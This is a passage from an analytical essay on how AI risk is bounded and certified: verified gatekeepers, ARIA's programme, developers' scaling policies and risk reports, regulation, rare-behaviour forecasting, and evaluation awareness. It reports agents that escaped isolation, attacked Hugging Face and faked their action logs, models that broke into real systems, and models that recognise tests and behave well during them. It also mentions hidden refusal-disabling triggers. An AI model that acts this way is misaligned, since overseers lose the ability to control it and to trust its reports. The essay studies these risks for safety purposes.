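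Cho and Sun's limit applies to the average error rate across released answers, so it suits frequent, minor errors better than catastrophes. A system that releases a million answers could get 50,000 of them wrong and still meet a 5% limit, however much damage the worst ones do. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁸ would take at least 230 million expert judgments without an error. The method has the advantage of needing no theory of the world, but it does require future questions to resemble the sample and both AI models to stay the same.

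### Whether anyone can build the world model

Critics doubt that anyone can model open-ended use well enough to support a guarantee. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, answers them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Zac Hatfield-Dodds replied that the approach suits only closed, well-understood domains. He complained that its advocates cite such domains to argue that it is feasible, but cite AI in general to argue that it is necessary. Another commenter asked how anyone could model human psychology well enough to guarantee that an AI system won't exploit it.

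The specification is also hard to write. According to *Science of Safe AI*, properties that depend on meaning typically have no mathematical form that a tool could verify. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model.

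Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its value. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way, by listing the ways they might behave and requiring safety in every case. The insulin model could allow for patients who skip their next meal, and the verifier would approve only doses that are safe whether or not the patient eats. This works if the list is short, but people can do so many things with a chatbot's answer that a verifier covering all of them might have to block nearly every answer.

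Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I put less weight on this argument than they do, because an AI system needs to predict only that one plan will work, while a verifier has to bound the risk from everything that could go wrong. A model hidden inside an AI system also wouldn't help people who need to inspect it. They reply more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes these explicit, though explicit assumptions can still be false.

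The proposal is more convincing for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that provably reject logins without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places, and DNA synthesisers that can't produce certain pathogens. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, explained in a comment on Ammann's reply how such a synthesiser could work. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and a gatekeeper between the AI system and the machine would refuse all others. The gatekeeper wouldn't need a model of the human body, because the board would already have judged which sequences are safe.

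Dalrymple and colleagues also expected AI to do much of the work of finding proofs. An AI system that interacts only with a proof checker needs little knowledge of the outside world, and people can rely on its proofs without trusting the system. Progress since 2024, such as the machine-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, supports this expectation. But mathematicians had already stated that hypothesis exactly, whereas for a hospital or a chatbot, somebody still has to write the specification and check the world model.

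### Britain's programme turns to cybersecurity

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. Its first plan was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

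ARIA has since changed most of that plan. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, treated a timely international consensus on gatekeepers as less likely and gave priority to making society more resilient.

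According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple is a technical advisor. ARIA cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, although first-round projects continue to their planned end. It said it did so because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. It is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

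More cybersecurity projects may follow. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a security product. AI would verify each product, and a separate team would attack it. Applications for that batch closed on 31 October 2026. Some theory projects have ended, but ARIA's *Funded projects* lists others as active, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

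Cybersecurity is a sensible place to try the new proof tools because software is much easier to model than a patient or a power grid, so success there would be only weak evidence that anyone can bound the harm from AI in open-ended use. The programme's plan also includes research on how people with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification. Without such an agreement, an operator has no legitimate basis for choosing a figure like the 1% a year used to derive the limit of 10⁻⁸ per action.

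## Frontier AI models: release decisions without an agreed failure probability

ARIA's programme is still studying how people could agree on an acceptable chance of harm, and companies keep releasing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) without an agreed figure. They compare a model's abilities with thresholds described mostly in words, add safeguards if the model crosses one, and write down why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

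### From a capability threshold to a signature

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July lists four abilities that call for stronger protection. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping people with basic technical training to make known types, and replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones. The other two are sabotaging an organisation that relies heavily on the model and automating the work of top research teams.

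Some of these thresholds contain numbers. For example, Anthropic would consider research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also count a doubling in the pace of AI progress if automation plausibly caused it. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81. But these numbers measure what a model can do, and none of the four thresholds includes an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Anthropic instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely.

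Anthropic's staff assess the risks in a report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about releases. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see the report after that decision. They must approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

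The first version of the policy, in 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it required safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained.

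The argument about competitors is reasonable for one company, but it doesn't limit the total risk. If ten developers each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, each can call its own contribution small, although together they add about two points. The US nuclear regulator handles a similar problem by comparing a plant's total risk with a benchmark and asking owners to track the combined effect of their changes, but nobody does this for AI developers.

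OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also rely on capability thresholds and judgement:

| Developer | Thresholds | Basis for release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four dangerous abilities | A judgement that the benefits justify the remaining risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
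| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | A safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for such harm.

### What "low" means in a risk report

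Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses words to express how likely its claims about misalignment are. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model's internal reasoning serves ends its developer would object to. The report rates models as "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, which are the skills needed to get around oversight without leaving evidence. It rates undetected, severe misalignment across many situations as "very unlikely".

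The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic divides each risk into the probability of misalignment, the expected harm if it occurs, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. A reactor's risk assessment has a similar structure, but Anthropic describes these factors in words, which can't be multiplied. The wording also obscures how much the claims depend on each other. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities.

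Suppose "unlikely" means a 10% chance of covert capabilities. Suppose also that undetected misalignment has a probability of 1% if models lack these capabilities and 20% if they have them. The overall probability is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

More than two-thirds of this risk comes from the chance that the first claim is wrong. If "unlikely" meant 25%, the total would be 5.75%. The same words could therefore describe risks that differ by a factor of two, even if everyone agreed on the other figures.

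Anthropic raised its overall rating for this kind of risk during 2026, from "very low but not negligible" in February to "very low, but higher than for" earlier models in April and "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the arguments in the August report still supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of those arguments.

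It is good practice for an estimate to allow for the possibility that the argument behind it is wrong, and few certificates do this. But without figures, a reader can't tell how large the allowance is or what probability "low" stands for.

Outside reviewers have disagreed with some of these ratings. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low" for the risk from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

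That disagreement is hard to settle because the tests no longer separate the models well. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged in February that it could not rule out a model crossing its research threshold without assessments "more subjective than we would like".

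The terms of a review also affect how much weight it deserves. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November review, METR had much wider access to private data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether they mattered to the findings.

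### Laws with numbers for everything except the probability

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Each developer defines its own tiers of systemic risk and explains how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable. They are based mainly on capabilities, though a developer may add risk estimates. The developer chooses the acceptable level of risk, much as providers of high-risk systems decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate" under the Act.

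California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. It covers catastrophes in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law sets numerical thresholds for the harm but describes its probability only as a "foreseeable and material risk".

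New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework, but auditors will have no legal limit to compare a model's risk with.

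The US government relies on voluntary access. According to Depp's essay *Certified Uncertain*, written for the advocacy group Committee for Justice, a June 2026 executive order created a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

### Whether to set a limit on the risk itself

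*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines the alternative of setting a limit on risk itself. For instance, a company might decide that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a limit is more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns what people want to avoid. It would also let a company compare different dangers and check whether a better safeguard offsets the added risk from a more capable model.

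But nobody can estimate these risks reliably, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to eventually set the limits.

Here is how the compromise could work. Suppose a release may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Experts estimate that ten groups a year would try to use the model for one, and that safeguards would fail to stop one group in twenty. The model may then raise an unstopped group's chance of success by at most

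0.001 / (10 × 0.05) = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

The company would ask biologists which laboratory problems a model would have to solve to give a group that much help, then use those problems as the capability test. If there were 100 such groups instead of ten, the permitted help would be ten times smaller, and the company would need to act at an earlier sign of ability. The calculation is crude, but with it the company can explain its choice of threshold and see which assumption to revise when circumstances change.

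The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders lowered the 1.5% estimate to about 0.4%.

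Most of the experts also expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but a test suggested that one had already done so by April 2025. If the experts misjudged the date of a measurable event by five years, they may also be wrong about the probability of an event that has never happened.

The spread is even wider for extreme outcomes. In the institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

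Such disagreement doesn't always prevent a decision. Suppose estimates of the risk added by a release range from 0.01% to 1% a year. Everyone would approve the release under a limit of 2% and reject it under a limit of 0.001%. The disagreement matters only if the limit falls inside the range, and then the decision-maker has to say whose estimate they are using and why.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that assurance requires a justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound. Testing alone can't justify that claim when the bound is demanding, so engineers also need to understand how the system works inside, which they can't yet do for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby would put simpler, better-understood safeguards around the model instead of relying on a failure probability for the model itself.

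This is a good reason to distrust a precise number, but it applies equally to the word "low". A company that releases a model has judged the risk small enough, whether or not it publishes a figure. Koessler and colleagues' compromise seems the best available option, provided the company publishes the range of estimates and doesn't adjust the limit after seeing the model's results.

### Forecasting failures that a small test can't show

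Some of the uncertainty arises because a model handles far more queries in use than in testing. A few thousand tests without a failure can support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. For a model that answers a billion queries a day, this bound would allow up to a million harmful answers daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to forecast behaviors that may be too rare to appear in testing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query it nearly always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful text, a developer can calculate it without repeated attempts by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of the text.

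The method then works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of queries and estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the much smaller shares that matter in use.

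The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. The theory predicts that the upper tails of many different distributions have nearly the same shape.

Consider an invented test of 1,000 queries. The worst query has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the tenth worst has one in a billion. The exponent has gone from 9 to 6, so it shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Extending the line gives:

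| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 |

An ordinary test that ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly find nothing. According to the forecast, a million queries will probably include one that gets the model to comply about once in 60 attempts. A user who finds that query can repeat it until it works.

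Jones, Tong and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of several harmful behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. That range is very useful to a developer who wants to fix a weakness before release, but it is much smaller than the increase from a few thousand tests to billions of queries a day.

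The forecast is also an estimate, without the kind of guarantee that the zero-failure formula provides. RoMA, the method for neural networks that fits a bell curve, has a similar weakness, though a line fitted only to the worst cases should predict the tail better than a bell curve does. Neither method would detect a separate cause of failure that the sample missed, such as a secret phrase that switches off a model's refusals. The forecast also assumes that users' queries resemble the sample, but attackers look for the worst queries.

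### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. Mowshowitz argues that this ability undermines the tests most in the case that matters, when a model is dangerous.

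Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence if misaligned models recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and runs a set of tests that would expose 95% of such models. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 0.3%. But if four in five misaligned models would recognise the tests and behave well, a pass lowers it only to 4.1%. Adding a second set of tests, just as good but just as recognisable, would barely help. It would lower the chance to 4.0%, because the same models would recognise both sets, which is a common-cause failure.

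The conclusions testers draw depend on the test conditions, which can also differ from what they intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. These incidents therefore don't show how the models would behave if they knew the targets were real.

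Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This review found no further case as serious. That is reassuring, but much of the search relied on a model to recognise another model's misconduct, and both could have the same blind spots.

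An incident at OpenAI in July posed a bigger problem for the statistics. Depp, citing an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators found faked records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

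The agents influenced each other's runs and falsified some of the evidence, which violates two of Ladkin's conditions for statistical testing. A count of successes and failures from such a test can't support any bound, however many agents took part.

### Tests that elicit too little, or expire too soon

A model passes a test of dangerous abilities by failing at the dangerous task, so a test that doesn't bring out its full ability makes it look safer than it is. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It considered the risk of a large underestimate low. But repeated attempts can make a big difference, and a determined attacker would keep trying. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

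Even a thorough test can become outdated within months. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes a simulated company network that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. The two newer OpenAI models took it over in every completed run without human help, at a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra.

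Some of the test conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company. But it invalidates any safety argument that relied on models being unable to do what these models did in the test, and the institute thinks it supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity.

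Reviewers have trouble keeping up with this pace. METR's November verdict on automated research concerned the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next release four days after METR published that verdict.

Srivastava suggests labelling every piece of evidence with an expiry date, the exact system version and a list of dependencies. A new model would then invalidate tests of the old model's abilities, while a test of an unchanged access control could remain valid. A reviewer could quickly see which parts of an old argument still apply, though Srivastava presents the proposal as untested.

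### Restrict, hold back or pause

Developers can choose who gets access to a model and with what safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to all users with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Axios reports that Anthropic doesn't plan to release "Model 2", the most capable model in the August report.

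Restricting access reduces misuse by outsiders but doesn't remove the danger of sabotage inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A more capable model used only for AI research could affect every later model, so an internal release needs its own safety argument.

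On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities. Amodei said that no incident had prompted these steps.

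The pause is a real sacrifice for the company and shows that a developer can hold back even when no law sets a limit. But "until the filters improve" doesn't specify how good they must become. Anthropic could set a maximum miss rate and use newly written attempts at misuse to test whether the filters stay below it. Attackers would then look for different attempts that work, so Anthropic would have to repeat the test regularly. Its policy already contains one goal that adapts to attackers, which is that its own testers should become better at finding ways around the safeguards than the outsiders it pays to report such weaknesses.

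### Correction instead of a licence

Depp opposes making tests a condition of release because no finite set of tests can show that a changing system will never misbehave with unfamiliar users, tools and surroundings. He thinks tests should help developers find and correct faults throughout a model's life, and governments shouldn't treat a result from one point in time as permission to release it. He bases this approach on drug manufacturing, where companies control the whole process because testing samples of the finished product can't guarantee its quality.

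He also expects a licensing system to protect large companies, which can afford the paperwork, from smaller competitors. Approval could also mislead the public into seeing it as a government guarantee, or prevent injured users from suing.

These are serious drawbacks, but the argument from finite tests doesn't rule out an enforceable limit. A regulator can refuse a release because the failure bound is too high or because the developer can't support the bound, without requiring proof that a system will never fail. Depp's own example includes such a limit, since manufacturers must meet legally enforceable standards as well as monitor their processes.

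Correction is also of little use against harm that can't be undone. Bloomfield and Rushby value recovery where society can tolerate some failures, but say it doesn't apply directly to risks that are irreversible or too large to accept. For example, a developer can patch a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but can't recall a model once its weights have been publicly available.

Finally, a fault can't be corrected until someone notices it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons misuse were off for eleven months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on the risk after discovering the gap. If one in ten million of those exchanges had sought help with bioweapons, about 13 would have gone unfiltered. A weekly test request planted in the contractors' traffic could have exposed the gap within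 days, and a regulator could make such checks a condition of keeping a model in use.
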